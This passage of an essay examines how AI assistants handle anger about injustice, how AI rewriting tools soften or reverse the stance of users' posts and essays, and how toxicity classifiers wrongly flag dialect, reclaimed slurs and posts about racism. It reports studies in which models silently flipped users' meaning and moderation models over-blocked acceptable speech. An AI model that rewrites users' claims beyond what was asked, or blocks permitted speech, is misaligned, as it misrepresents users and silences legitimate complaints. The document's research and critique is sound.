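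Baldwin said in 1961 that a relatively conscious Black American was "in a rage almost all the time," and that a writer had to control this rage or it would destroy him. Srinivasan uses the term affective injustice for situations in which people must choose between responding aptly to an injustice and improving their own position. Having to choose is an extra burden on people who have already been wronged. Other philosophers have found the idea too loose, and Gallegos (2021) noted that nobody had worked out what makes something an affective injustice. Srinivasan's hard case is a man whose anger at racism dangerously raises his blood pressure. She is inclined to count this as affective injustice, though no one punishes him for being angry.

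If the hotel gives fewer shifts to workers who complain, Ines faces such a choice. Staying calm is then good advice, but only because of how the manager behaves. Srinivasan compares it to telling women to avoid rape by not drinking, which treats men's conduct as a fixed fact. An assistant that privately gave each worker this advice would help them individually to put up with the manager. But Srinivasan is also troubled by the opposite advice, "nurse your anger!", because it may sacrifice a suffering person to a cause. An assistant that urged Ines to confront the manager would be risking her wages.

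Srinivasan gives a reason to reject the view that Ines can feel as angry as she likes as long as she doesn't act angry. For many people, she argues, a raised voice or a scowl is part of being angry, so the permission is empty unless they retrain themselves. She argues that for Baldwin, getting angry involved finding a stinging phrase. That is also a reason for caution about software that edits the anger out of messages. She does not extend this defense to violence, and accepts that if someone can only get angry by hurting people, telling them not to hurt anyone means telling them not to be angry.

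### Feeling better and doing less

Psychologists have evidence that anger about injustice leads people to protest. *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action* combined 182 published effects and found that a sense of injustice, a belief that the group can succeed, and identification with the group each had a medium-sized effect on collective action. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) extended this work to 403 samples with 123,707 people and added morality as a fourth motive. The effects are smaller but still sizeable when researchers measure what people do instead of what they say they will do. Emotional reactions to injustice usually predict action better than the judgment that something is unjust, so Ines could remain convinced that the hotel is cheating and still become less likely to act.

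Ford, Feinberg and colleagues looked for this trade-off among 1,552 people who had voted for Hillary Clinton, in *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (2018). Reappraisal means changing how you think about a situation to feel better, for example by deciding it is less dire than it seemed. Among 140 students surveyed within three weeks of the election, those who had used reappraisal more had protested, donated and volunteered less (a correlation of about −0.27). In a second sample, of 222 online workers, those who had used it more intended to do less over the following two months (−0.15). Among the 145 who answered again in January, reappraisal was less strongly linked to what they had actually done, and whether the link was statistically significant depended on the method used.

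The next two samples, of 285 and 305 people, watched three minutes of news footage about Donald Trump. Those who managed to reappraise it felt less angry and planned less political action (−0.28 and −0.22). But people who care less about politics may find it easier to take a relaxed view of the news, so these correlations cannot show that reappraisal reduced political action.

The last two studies were experiments, with 305 and 295 people. Ford and colleagues asked a randomly chosen half to reappraise a two-minute clip about Trump's first 100 days, and asked the others to let themselves feel whatever they felt. The reappraisal instructions resemble the first reply to Ines. Ford and colleagues told people that chronic distress can harm health and relationships, so it was important to manage such emotions, and suggested consoling thoughts, such as that in 20 years this would look like "a blip."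 The reappraisal group was less angry, averaging 3.65 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.33 for the others. In the second experiment, the averages were 4.10 and 4.52.

However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much political action they planned in either experiment. Ford and colleagues report an indirect effect, in which the instructions lowered negative emotion and people with less negative emotion planned to do less. This is weaker evidence than a direct difference between the groups, because they randomized the instructions but not the emotion. People who care a lot about politics may be both angrier and more active, and briefly calming them might not change their plans. The experiments also don't rule out a small reduction in planned action. If the statistical model is right, the first experiment's drop in anger would reduce planned action by about a tenth of a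 standard deviation, which groups of 150 people would probably be too small to detect.

A later project by some of the same researchers found a way of coping that may avoid the trade-off. Nieman Lab reports that more than 1,000 Americans kept diaries for 14 or 21 days about the political story they had thought about most and how they responded to it. Common ways of managing emotions were associated with greater well-being but less action. People who succeeded in accepting their emotions without trying to change them also felt better, and were no less politically active. In the University of Toronto's *Researchers find a daily dose of politics leads to stress*, Ford recommends staying in touch with such emotions and seeing them as a valid response. The diary findings are only correlational, but they suggest that an assistant does no harm by telling Ines that her anger makes sense. Harm is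 more likely if it encourages her to see the hotel's conduct as less serious than it is.

None of these studies involved a chatbot or measured what happened to a particular grievance. Clinton voters were upset about an election that nobody could rerun, while Ines wants money from a manager she sees every week. The claim that supportive chatbots make people drop legitimate complaints is therefore an inference. An audit could test how chatbots respond to anger. Researchers could write complaints about discrimination, abuse and unpaid work, each in an angry and a flat version, and send both to several assistants. Coders would then record whether each reply mentioned what the offender did, asked about the facts, or named anyone who could put things right. If the assistants answered the angry versions with more coping tips and fewer questions about the facts, they would be treating anger as a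 symptom. Researchers would have to follow real users to learn whether they pursued their complaints.

### When calming helps

Sometimes Ines needs sleep more than an analysis of employment law. Someone shaking with rage at one in the morning is unlikely to compare schedules carefully, and the breathing exercise might let her do it the next day. Lorde, a strong defender of anger, says that women of color had to learn to orchestrate their furies so that the furies did not tear them apart. The first reply would be much better if, after the advice about sleep, the assistant offered to go through the unpaid hours with her in the morning.

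Calm matters even more when anger puts someone in danger. A woman whose partner hits her has good reason to be furious, but if anger hides risk from her, as Lepoutre describes, she may confront him when she should be leaving. An assistant should then help her get somewhere safe first, and it can do so while saying plainly that he is in the wrong.

Some anger rests on a mistake, and comfort alone does not correct it. Suppose a man writes that he is furious because immigrants took his job. If the assistant tells him that losing work is painful and suggests a walk, he may feel better but go on blaming immigrants. If it asks who made the decision and what reason the company gave, he may discover that the factory moved or that a machine now does his work, though he might well prefer to be comforted.

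## Tools that soften the wording of what people write

Suppose Ines gets some sleep, compares schedules with her colleagues and then writes a message to the whole kitchen staff: "The hotel steals an hour and forty minutes from each of us every week, and we let it." A civility nudge might prompt her to reconsider, or a rephrasing tool might offer a friendlier version. Either one can change her complaint before anyone else reads it.

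### How the tools work

A nudge begins when the writer presses send and a toxicity classifier scores the draft. If the score is above a limit the platform has chosen, the platform holds the message back and shows a short prompt. The software doesn't edit the draft, and the writer can send it as it is, change it or delete it. If the prompt doesn't show which words raised the score, the writer has to guess, and Ines might guess "steals", the word that states her complaint.

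A rephrasing tool passes the draft to a language model with an instruction such as "make this more polite and keep the meaning". The model generates a new text from the draft and the instruction, so any word can change, including words that nobody would call rude. The writer then accepts, edits or rejects the new text. In a simple tool, only the writer checks whether the meaning is the same, and the writer may be in a hurry and pleased with how well the new version reads.

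Companies don't always say that these tools soften wording. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) notes that LinkedIn, a professional networking site, offered for more than two years to improve its users' posts, and dropped the feature in 2026. Someone who asks for a better post hasn't asked for a milder one, and may not check whether the tool has toned it down.

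### What the early experiments found

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes a randomized experiment in which Twitter prompted some users to reconsider drafts that its software had flagged as offensive. These users posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than users who saw no prompt. They sent 69% of the flagged drafts unchanged, revised 22% and deleted 9%. They also wrote fewer offensive tweets later, and their tweets drew fewer offensive replies.

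The nudge made Twitter slightly less hostile, and most writers who saw it ignored it. A determined dissenter would have lost only a few seconds. But the researchers counted only offensive tweets, so their results don't show whether any of the deleted drafts contained an accusation that people ought to have heard. The writers who deleted their drafts may also have been the least sure of themselves.

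In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired people in the United States who disagreed about gun control and had them chat online. In some pairs, one person regularly received suggested rewordings of their messages from GPT-3, an early large language model. The suggestions restated the partner's point, acknowledged it or made the message more polite. People accepted about two thirds of them and could always send their own words instead.

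People whose partners had this help rated the conversation more highly and were more willing to respect the other side's right to its views. The tone improved, but the content of the conversations did not change systematically, and neither side changed its position on gun policy. This is good evidence that software can make an argument more civil without removing the disagreement. Restating or acknowledging a partner's point adds to a message and can leave the writer's own claim unchanged, so the result is weaker evidence about tools that rewrite the claim itself.

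### Essays that stop taking sides

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly chose 55 who could use a chatbot however they liked. About half of the 55 ignored the chatbot or wrote most of the essay themselves, and their essays resembled those of people without a chatbot. The rest relied on it heavily. Another language model judged which side each essay took, and the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people without a chatbot. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else was with theirs.

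This doesn't prove that the chatbot made people neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned access to it, but the participants decided how much to use it, and people with no firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write the essay. The essay question, about money and happiness, is also mild and doesn't involve accusing anyone.

Their second test avoids the problem of self-selection. They asked three models to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, in several ways. Even when asked to correct only grammar, the models changed the meaning more than the students did when revising their own work. One student had concluded that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." A grammar edit by one of Anthropic's Claude models turned this doubt into a plan for introducing the cars, saying that America was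 not ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages."

The models used more emotional words in the essays, both positive and negative, which complicates the idea that AI removes feeling from writing. But they cut pronouns by between 31% and 56%, even when asked for minimal edits. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as a move away from personal experience toward impersonal prose. It could also weaken an accusation, because "you" and "we" often identify who is responsible.

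Criticism may also become a little kinder when people use a model to write it. Abdulhai and colleagues compared two reviews of each of about 9,000 papers submitted to an AI conference, one written by a person and one that detection software attributed to AI. The reviews attributed to AI gave an average score of 4.43, and the human reviews gave 4.13.

### Rewritten political posts

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine models on 13 contested topics. In one task, they asked the models to improve real tweets about subjects such as feminism, abortion and atheism while keeping the user's voice and meaning. They used a set of classifiers to score each tweet's stance on its topic from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), before and after the edit.

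The edits pushed opinions in consistent directions. Google's gemma-3-12b-it moved posts toward support on every topic in this task except atheism, which it moved posts against. It turned 60.8% of the tweets opposing feminism into supportive ones, and 0.4% of the supportive tweets into opposing ones. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model in the test, reversed fewer of the opposing tweets on feminism (18.8%) and 0.9% of the supportive ones. On abortion, it reversed 5.6% of the opposing tweets and 0.9% of the supportive ones.

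Some of these flips are probably classifier errors, since the classifiers were about 87% accurate on the original tweets. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) describes software that rewords a post until a classifier labels it differently. Human reviewers agreed that the reworded posts kept their core meaning, yet a classifier no longer labeled a calmer version of an anti-abortion post as anti-abortion. The software searches for such errors, so they should be rarer in ordinary editing. Some flips are also unmistakable, as when a model from Meta's Llama family turned a tweet that called abortion murder into one that praised a strong woman and ended with "#ProChoice".

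A writer would presumably notice that and reject it, so the smaller changes matter more. In another example, a feminist remarks sarcastically that wanting to make the world better for everyone apparently makes the writer ugly. The Llama version says the writer is proud to stand up for equality and "unapologetically beautiful". The classifiers scored it as much more feminist than the original, 0.97 against 0.70. But the original tweet complained about people who insult feminists, and the new version leaves out the insult, a loss that classifiers measuring only which side a post is on cannot detect.

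These shifts don't always work against dissenters. Models tended to turn arguments for the death penalty into arguments against it, which would help someone who opposes executions in a town that supports them. An atheist in a religious town might fare worse, because models tended to edit posts about atheism against it, even though they wrote favorably of atheism when asked for a statement. This inconsistency makes it hard to predict which way a model will push. *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions* (Greco, La Cava and colleagues, 2025) studied moral language more directly and found that 12 models altered the moral content of texts to varying degrees, depending on the editing task and the instructions.

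Small shifts can build up when many people use the same tool. Tsirtsis and colleagues adapt a standard model of how opinions spread, in which a person's next opinion is

λ × (starting opinion) + (1 − λ) × (average opinion that the person's contacts appear to hold).

Here λ measures stubbornness. If a tool edits everyone's posts, an opinion x appears to others as m·x + (1 − m)·ν, where ν is the opinion the tool pulls toward and m is how much of the original survives. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people balances out, the long-run shift in average opinion equals the shift from a single round of editing multiplied by

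(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

Suppose average opinion starts at 0.4, the tool pulls toward 0.7, λ is 0.3 and m is 0.8. One round of edits makes the average post look 0.06 more favorable. Readers then move toward what they read, their next posts reflect that change, and the tool edits those posts too. Average opinion ends up about 0.095 higher, roughly 1.6 times the first shift. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 accounts, the largest shift was 8.9 times the initial one.

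These results come from a model that assumes users accept every edit and readers take the edited posts at face value. The model also places all opinions on one line from against to in favor. Ines's claim that the hotel is stealing and that the staff allow it would lose most of its force if it became "unpaid cleaning is unfair", though both statements are on the same side.

### Softened complaints to officials

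People who complain to an authority want someone to act, so it matters whether polite wording makes their problem seem less pressing. Zhang and Nie (2026), in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, expected polite wording to have this effect. They had GPT-4o rewrite 20 real exchanges from a Chinese website where citizens write to local leaders. They told it to soften accusatory or emotional language in the citizens' messages and keep the essential details. Then 214 civil servants each rated six citizens' messages, three original and three rewritten, without knowing that AI had changed any of them.

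The civil servants rated the rewritten messages as more polite (by 0.52 points on a five-point scale), more respectful (0.39), clearer (0.15) and easier to answer (0.13). Ratings of urgency fell by 0.07, and of how much empathy a reply needed by 0.11. Neither drop was statistically significant, so the evidence did not support Zhang and Nie's hypothesis. A citizen reporting a broken water main seems better off sending the polite version.

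The data are compatible with a small drop in urgency, of up to about 0.17 points. The average rating for needed empathy fell from 3.50 to 3.24 for complaints and rose slightly for emergencies. Perhaps softening preserves urgency when the facts convey it, as when a street has had no water for three days, but reduces it when it depends on how the citizen feels. The civil servants rated the messages but did not have to decide which to deal with first, and nobody asked them whom each message blamed.

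AI editing also improved how citizens received the government's replies. The 220 citizens who rated them were more satisfied with the AI-edited versions, felt more heard and trusted the government more. The editing could clarify a reply and outline the next steps, but it could not fix the problem behind the complaint, so an office that used it might face fewer angry citizens without resolving more of their complaints.

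### How small edits add up

In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) describe a system designed to preserve more of the writer's meaning. It suggests edits to arguments from online debates, and the writer can accept or reject each edit separately. They count an argument as inappropriate if its author shows no commitment to the discussion, if its meaning is unclear, or if it uses "toxic emotions", meaning emotional appeals that are deceptive or so intense that they discourage critical thought.

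The instructions to the model include a worked example from a debate about abortion. The writer addresses everyone talking about "RAPE" and adds "let me ask you one thing!!!!" The example changes this to "For those discussing rape, consider this:" and gives "Toxic Emotions" as the reason for lowercasing the word and replacing the phrase with the exclamation marks. Removing the exclamation marks loses little. But putting one word in capitals is hardly a deceptive appeal, and it shows which objection the writer is impatient to answer. The writer then compares ending a pregnancy after rape to cutting off a broken arm, which could hurt a reader however politely it was phrased.

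To preserve meaning, Ziegenbein and colleagues trained the system to make edits that pass several checks. One check scores how similar a sentence is before and after an edit, and accepts the edit only if the two versions are about as similar as in nearly all human revisions. The researchers then fed the system's output back into it for 11 rounds. The share of arguments classified as appropriate by an automated classifier rose from 42% after one round to 66%, while similarity to the original argument, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.74 to 0.50. Most individual edits stayed close to the sentence they changed, but together they moved the argument away from what its author had meant, which the researchers call meaning drift.

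Three native English speakers compared versions of 100 arguments for overall quality and ranked the version from the eleventh round first 82% of the time. They had not written the arguments, so a change in meaning did not affect them. A developer who tuned a tool on such judgments would be rewarding changes in meaning. Ziegenbein and colleagues warn that people could misuse their system for "tone policing", which would affect marginalized groups most, and recommend that writers review every edit.

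### From blame to preference

The woman who objects to pig crates could lose her claim in the same gradual way if she typed, "Keeping pigs in crates is wrong, and everyone who buys the pork shares the blame," and pressed a button marked "friendlier" three times.

The first press might give her, "I believe keeping pigs in crates is wrong, and people who buy the pork share some of the responsibility." This is milder, but her brother can still dispute the same points, by saying that crates are acceptable or that farmers and regulators are responsible, not shoppers. The change may even improve her claim, since a shopper who has never heard of crates is surely less to blame than a farmer who installs them.

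After the second press, her sentence reads, "I'm concerned about how pigs in crates are treated, and we could all be more mindful about the pork we buy." The blame is gone, and her brother can agree with all of it while he carves. "Concerned" describes her state of mind, much as "undervalued" did for Ines.

The third press produces, "I'd love to see more crate-free pork on the table!" She is now expressing only a preference, and her brother can answer that he likes the usual kind. Each version resembles the one before it, so if she compares only the last two, she may never notice that she has stopped objecting.

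### Whether softer wording persuades more people

Defenders of these tools can reply that people learn nothing from an accusation they won't listen to, and some evidence supports them. Simpson and colleagues found that an uncompromising demand made an animal rights group less popular, and the students in Schwitzgebel's study bought less meat after a calm class discussion. The woman's mildest sentence does more for the pigs than her original if it persuades six relatives to buy crate-free pork and the original persuades none.

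Not all of this supports softening, though. The class discussion was polite but kept the moral claim that eating meat is wrong, just as the first friendly version of the woman's sentence kept hers. In the gun-control chats, politeness made people more respectful but did not change their views on policy. And relatives who switch to crate-free pork to please her have not learned that anything was wrong with what they bought before, so they may switch back when the price goes up.

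Writers can also soften their wording on purpose, as Martin Luther King Jr. did toward the clergymen he addressed in "Letter from Birmingham Jail." But a writer who accepts a tool's suggestion without comparing it with the draft has not decided which passages to soften.

One way to tell whether a change of tone has changed the content is to compare what a listener would have to accept or answer in each version. In an argument about pigs, an insult to a brother's intelligence gives him nothing to answer on the subject, so a tool can safely delete it. It can also remove most exclamation marks and capitals used for emphasis. But words such as "blame", "wrong" and "steals" state a judgment, and a listener who accepts a softer version may no longer have to consider that judgment.

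Anger is a harder case because, if Srinivasan is right about its value, a message that loses its anger loses something even if it keeps every fact. But a reader can usually tell that a writer is angry from a plain sentence about what happened. Ines could keep "steals" and drop "and we let it", since that phrase might make her colleagues defensive.

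## Automated moderation and errors against marginalized speakers

A writer who rejects every suggested rewording still has to get the message past the platform's moderation system. If Ines posts in a neighborhood group that the hotel steals an hour and forty minutes from each worker every week, software may score the post before anyone reads it. Facebook's software removed 27 million pieces of hate speech in the last three months of 2020, 97% of them before any user complained, according to Stanford HAI, the university's artificial intelligence institute. Such software also flags some acceptable speech, and researchers call these mistakes false positives.

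### From labeled comments to removal

Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, became the standard toxicity classifier in research. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times used it in its comment system. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. People read a large set of comments and label the toxic ones. A model learns which patterns of wording go with that label, then gives any new text a score from 0 to 1. The website chooses a threshold, say 0.7, and might delete comments above it, hold them for a human moderator, show them to fewer people or display a civility nudge.

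The labels determine what the software learns to catch. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion, but its instructions let raters apply the label for either reason alone. A rater could therefore label the woman's claim about pork as toxic, however politely she worded it, because it might make a cousin leave the table. Raters also differ in what they want removed. *Whose Judgments Count* (2026) had people of different genders, races and sexual orientations judge the same comments, then simulated moderation with different mixes of judges. The mix affected which comments were removed, and platforms rarely disclose who does the judging.

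Perspective's scores can overstate the probability that a comment is toxic, because Jigsaw adjusted them to a data set in which half the comments were toxic, and real discussions contain a far smaller share. Suppose a comment scores 0.7, and that this is exactly the right probability for that data set. The odds that it is toxic are then 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. On a site where 5% of comments are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of even, so the same comment has odds of about 0.12 to 1, a probability of 11%. If the site deleted comments with this score, about eight in nine of the deletions would be mistakes.

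Perspective also scores text without any information about the writer, the target or the conversation, and it ignores everything after the first 501 characters. A post that opens by quoting a threat and condemns it only after that point could get the same score as the threat itself.

In many newer systems, the platform gives a language model a written policy and a post, and the model judges whether the post breaks the policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares several of these systems. Google's ShieldGemma turns the model's relative likelihood of answering "Yes" or "No" into a probability, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 checks a post against 14 categories of hazard and returns a verdict. A platform can sometimes change a written policy in an afternoon, whereas changing a classifier requires new labels and retraining. But a short policy can't cover every case, so the model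 has to fill the gaps. ShieldGemma's policy forbids racial slurs and allows positive references to protected groups, so it is unclear whether it allows a slur that a member of the group uses affectionately. The systems also disagree with each other. *AI hate speech detectors show major inconsistencies, new study reveals* (Petrova, 2025) describes research in which one system flagged a text as hateful and another accepted it.

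### Why harmless words raise a score

The word "gay" appears more often in insults aimed at gay men than in comments on unrelated subjects, so a model trained on such comments can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. In its own early tests, Jigsaw found that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. MIT Center for Civic Media's *Filtering Rudeness on Social Media* reports the same problem with "black", "woman" and "deaf".

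Dialect can raise a score in a similar way. The MIT article gives "You betta do it sis" as an example of encouragement in African American English that Perspective may flag. In a 2019 study of five collections of abusive tweets, researchers blamed such bias on an oversampling of Black people's posts, according to Colorlines, a news site about race. If a collection contains many abusive tweets in a dialect and few ordinary ones, a model can learn to treat the dialect as a sign of abuse.

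People who report abuse often have to repeat it, as King did in his letter from Birmingham. A woman describing what a man shouted at her on a bus may have to quote a slur. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) examines the posts on which Perspective and human readers differed most. Some of the posts quoted or reclaimed a slur. The human readers recognized this, but Perspective still gave them high scores. Another post paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname.

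Language models also tend to over-flag comments that contain the word "you". *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) tested seven models on news comments that human raters had labeled. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged a sentence that recommended an "awesome article" to "you", but not the same sentence with "they".

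Haiku flagged far more comments than the raters did, so a stricter threshold would reduce these errors. But even when Yue let each model flag only as many comments as the raters had, the models were 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a non-toxic comment that said "you" or "your" at least four times as one that used neither word. People making moral criticisms often address those they blame, and the woman could naturally make her point by saying "you pay for those crates."

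### What unequal error rates cost

Suppose two groups each post 10,000 comments a month. In both groups, 5% of comments are abusive, and a classifier catches 80% of the abuse. But it wrongly flags 4% of the acceptable comments from group A and 12% of those from group B.

| Comments per month | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 500 | 500 |
| Abusive and flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Acceptable | 9,500 | 9,500 |
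| Acceptable but flagged | 380 | 1,140 |
| All flagged | 780 | 1,540 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 49% | 74% |

Group B loses 760 more acceptable comments than group A, although its members are no more abusive. A manager who saw only the totals would think group B was twice as abusive. If group B writes a tenth of the comments on the site, the classifier is still right about 94% of all comments, so the problem is hard to see from its overall accuracy. Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce wrong flags but let through more abuse, including abuse aimed at group B.

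If errors are independent, someone who posts 20 acceptable comments a month has a 56% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once if they are in group A, and a 92% chance if they are in group B. The errors probably aren't independent, because people who often write about race or sexuality will trigger the same mistake repeatedly. These people could lose their accounts while others in the same group never notice a problem.

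Maarten Sap and colleagues measured racial bias in hate speech detection in 2019. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's algorithm for detecting hate speech looks racially biased*, one of their two models wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets by African American authors. In larger collections, one of which held 5.4 million tweets, the models were 1.5 times as likely to label posts by African American authors as offensive, and Perspective showed similar bias. The 46% figure is stronger evidence because it covers only inoffensive tweets, while a gap in how often a model flags two groups might also reflect differences in what they post. Human labels are also an imperfect standard, since Sap and colleagues found that raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew it was in African American English.

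Thiago Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021) ran drag queens' tweets through Perspective and found that many of the queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often greet friends with mock insults, which software can easily mistake for real ones. Rebecca Dorn, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, found more broadly that the less represented a gender group was, the higher its tweets scored for toxicity (USC Viterbi, *Flagged for Being Queer*, 2024).

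### Posts that describe racism

Unlike Sap and Dias Oliva, who studied how people talk, Cinoo Lee studied the topics they discuss. *Won't you be my neighbor* (Lee, 2023) compared accounts of racial discrimination on a neighborhood social network with accounts of bad experiences unrelated to race. Both kinds of post describe something unpleasant, so the comparison helps separate the effect of mentioning racism from the effect of complaining.

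In a 2024 journal article, Lee and colleagues reported that five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts describing discrimination for removal. Users of the network did the same, perhaps because a post about a racist neighbor accuses someone who may be reading it.

The bias among users makes the problem harder to fix. Classifiers learn from labels that people supply, and platforms usually offer human review to correct a classifier's mistakes. A reviewer who shares the users' bias will uphold the mistaken removal.

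Lee and colleagues then found in an experiment that Black Americans who merely saw such a post suppressed viewed the community, and their own place in it, more negatively. Lee's dissertation describes these bystanders as more alienated from both the community and the platform. Alienation does not necessarily stop people from posting, but seeing a neighbor's post suppressed gives them a reason not to write a similar one.

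In the last part of the research, Lee and colleagues found that reframing the platform's guidelines reduced silencing by people across the political spectrum. This is encouraging because a platform can rewrite its guidelines much more easily than it can change its users' politics.

Even when posts about racism stay up, readers may not learn from them. Sanchez, Harrington and colleagues (2024), in *Observers of social media discussions about racial discrimination condemn denial*, note that sharing experiences of racism can raise awareness and start meaningful conversations. But they found that people who watched these discussions both condemned others for denying the discrimination and adopted the denial themselves.

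### Reclaimed slurs and better instructions

If reframed guidelines help people, clearer instructions might help language models. Reclaimed slurs are a hard test because members of a group can use a word with affection or pride while outsiders still use it to attack them. For *IYKYK*, Chance and colleagues recruited 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators through professional groups for people in AI. The annotators labeled 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. For each post, they said whether they would want a moderation system to report it if the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and if the author did not.

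The annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than random, they averaged 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Interviews suggested that personal history with a word explained some of the disagreement. Chance and colleagues conclude that hiring members of a community does not by itself produce reliable labels.

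They also compared Perspective's score for each post with the share of annotators who would report it. For posts containing the n-word, the two differed by 0.42 on average when annotators imagined a Black author and by 0.14 when they imagined someone else. Perspective in effect scored every post as if an outsider had written it, which fits Black users' reports of censoring themselves online to avoid suppression.

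Chance and Chang then used the 300 posts to audit eight newer systems, with Perspective for comparison. Four were general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat. The others were moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. They measured whether each system distinguished reclaimed uses from derogatory ones as most annotators had. Agreement with the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 means chance, and it was negative for nearly every system on the n-word. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only after they received extra definitions.

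WildGuard flagged every post that used reclaimed language. Its developers built it mainly to check what people ask chatbots, so this result mostly shows what can happen when a platform reuses a tool made for another purpose.

The extra definitions, which explained the difference between reclaimed and derogatory uses, helped GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma improved most overall, from 0.45 to 0.64 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many reclaimed posts a system finds with how often it is right when it identifies one. Part of the gain came from leniency, because the definitions lowered the estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The system might therefore miss more real abuse.

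Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard could not use the definitions. For the models that explained their verdicts, the definitions changed the explanations more than the verdicts. When given the definitions, these models used words such as "reclamatory" even to justify calling a post derogatory.

The audit probably overstates the models' errors, because its answer key is a majority vote among people who often disagreed. Several of the models are also old, and newer ones may handle context better, although Yue found that 2026 models still make systematic errors. Chance and Chang recommend that platforms send posts whose meaning depends on the speaker to human reviewers and let communities help write the policy. Given Lee's findings about human flagging, the choice of reviewers matters a great deal.

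### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective API on December 31, 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool, and the company will not help users switch to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 50 that measure online discussion with it and 61 that use it to evaluate language models. Once the service ends, nobody will be able to repeat a test of drag queens' tweets on Perspective to see whether its bias has shrunk.

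Comparisons over time were already unreliable because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. Researchers could measure Perspective's bias but not explain it, because Jigsaw never documented who its raters were. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, which preserve a record of how it rated them but cannot be used to score new text.

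Some of Perspective's errors may outlast the service, because developers used it to remove toxic text from the data that language models learn from. If it over-flagged African American English, the filtered data contained fewer ordinary uses of that dialect, and platforms may now use models trained on that data as moderators.

The replacements could also mislead researchers about whether arguments become more toxic as they get longer. Under human labels, the share of toxic comments in Yue's data falls by 0.12 percentage points with each additional reply in a chain. Under Haiku's labels, it rises by 0.93 points, largely because people in long exchanges say "you" more often. A platform that relied on Haiku's figure might cut long arguments short.

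### Errors against dissenting content

A classifier can make mistakes against a group without suppressing dissent, as when it flags a friend's encouragement because of its dialect. If it blocked everyone who wrote that pork buyers share the blame for cruelty, it would suppress dissent, but an audit by race or gender might find no disparity.

Evidence of the second kind of error is thinner. The clearest concerns counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose hateful posts. Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Kristina Gligorić and others, who found that software censors counterspeech when it cannot tell using a slur from mentioning one, and that teaching it the difference helps. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) reports that activists and journalists in the Middle East said Facebook's algorithms had mistaken their posts for terrorist propaganda and removed their accounts. Facebook acknowledged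 that human moderators had to review such decisions. The complaints don't show how often these mistakes happen.

People also suppress dissent without software. BuzzFeed News found that volunteer moderators on Nextdoor, a neighborhood social network, removed posts containing "Black Lives Matter" within days of the company tweeting the phrase.

Sometimes the problem is the moderation rule itself. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) describes how Facebook deleted a post about racism as hate speech because it targeted "white men". The deletion may have been correct under a rule that treats attacks on every race alike, and a more accurate classifier would only enforce that rule more reliably. A 2021 press investigation, republished by the Black advocacy organization IBW21, found that such race-blind policies left minorities more likely to encounter racist language on Facebook. But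 a rule that protected some races more than others would require the company to decide which groups count as powerful.

Crude language can also serve a moral purpose. *Online toxic speech as positioning acts* examines a Telegram group in Medellín, Colombia, where some members used toxic speech to show that they would step in against violence toward women. The same group abused migrants, and its members mostly weren't trying to change the conditions behind the violence. Removing all the toxic messages would have removed expressions of solidarity as well as xenophobia.

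Careful wording can get hostile speech past moderators. Communication Currents' *The plausible deniability playbook* discusses how racially coded terms such as "thug" and "criminal migrant" let people spread racist ideas while denying any racism. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech. A filter that catches blunt words but misses coded ones therefore favors defenders of an accepted practice, who can usually make their case in mild words, as the Birmingham clergymen did.

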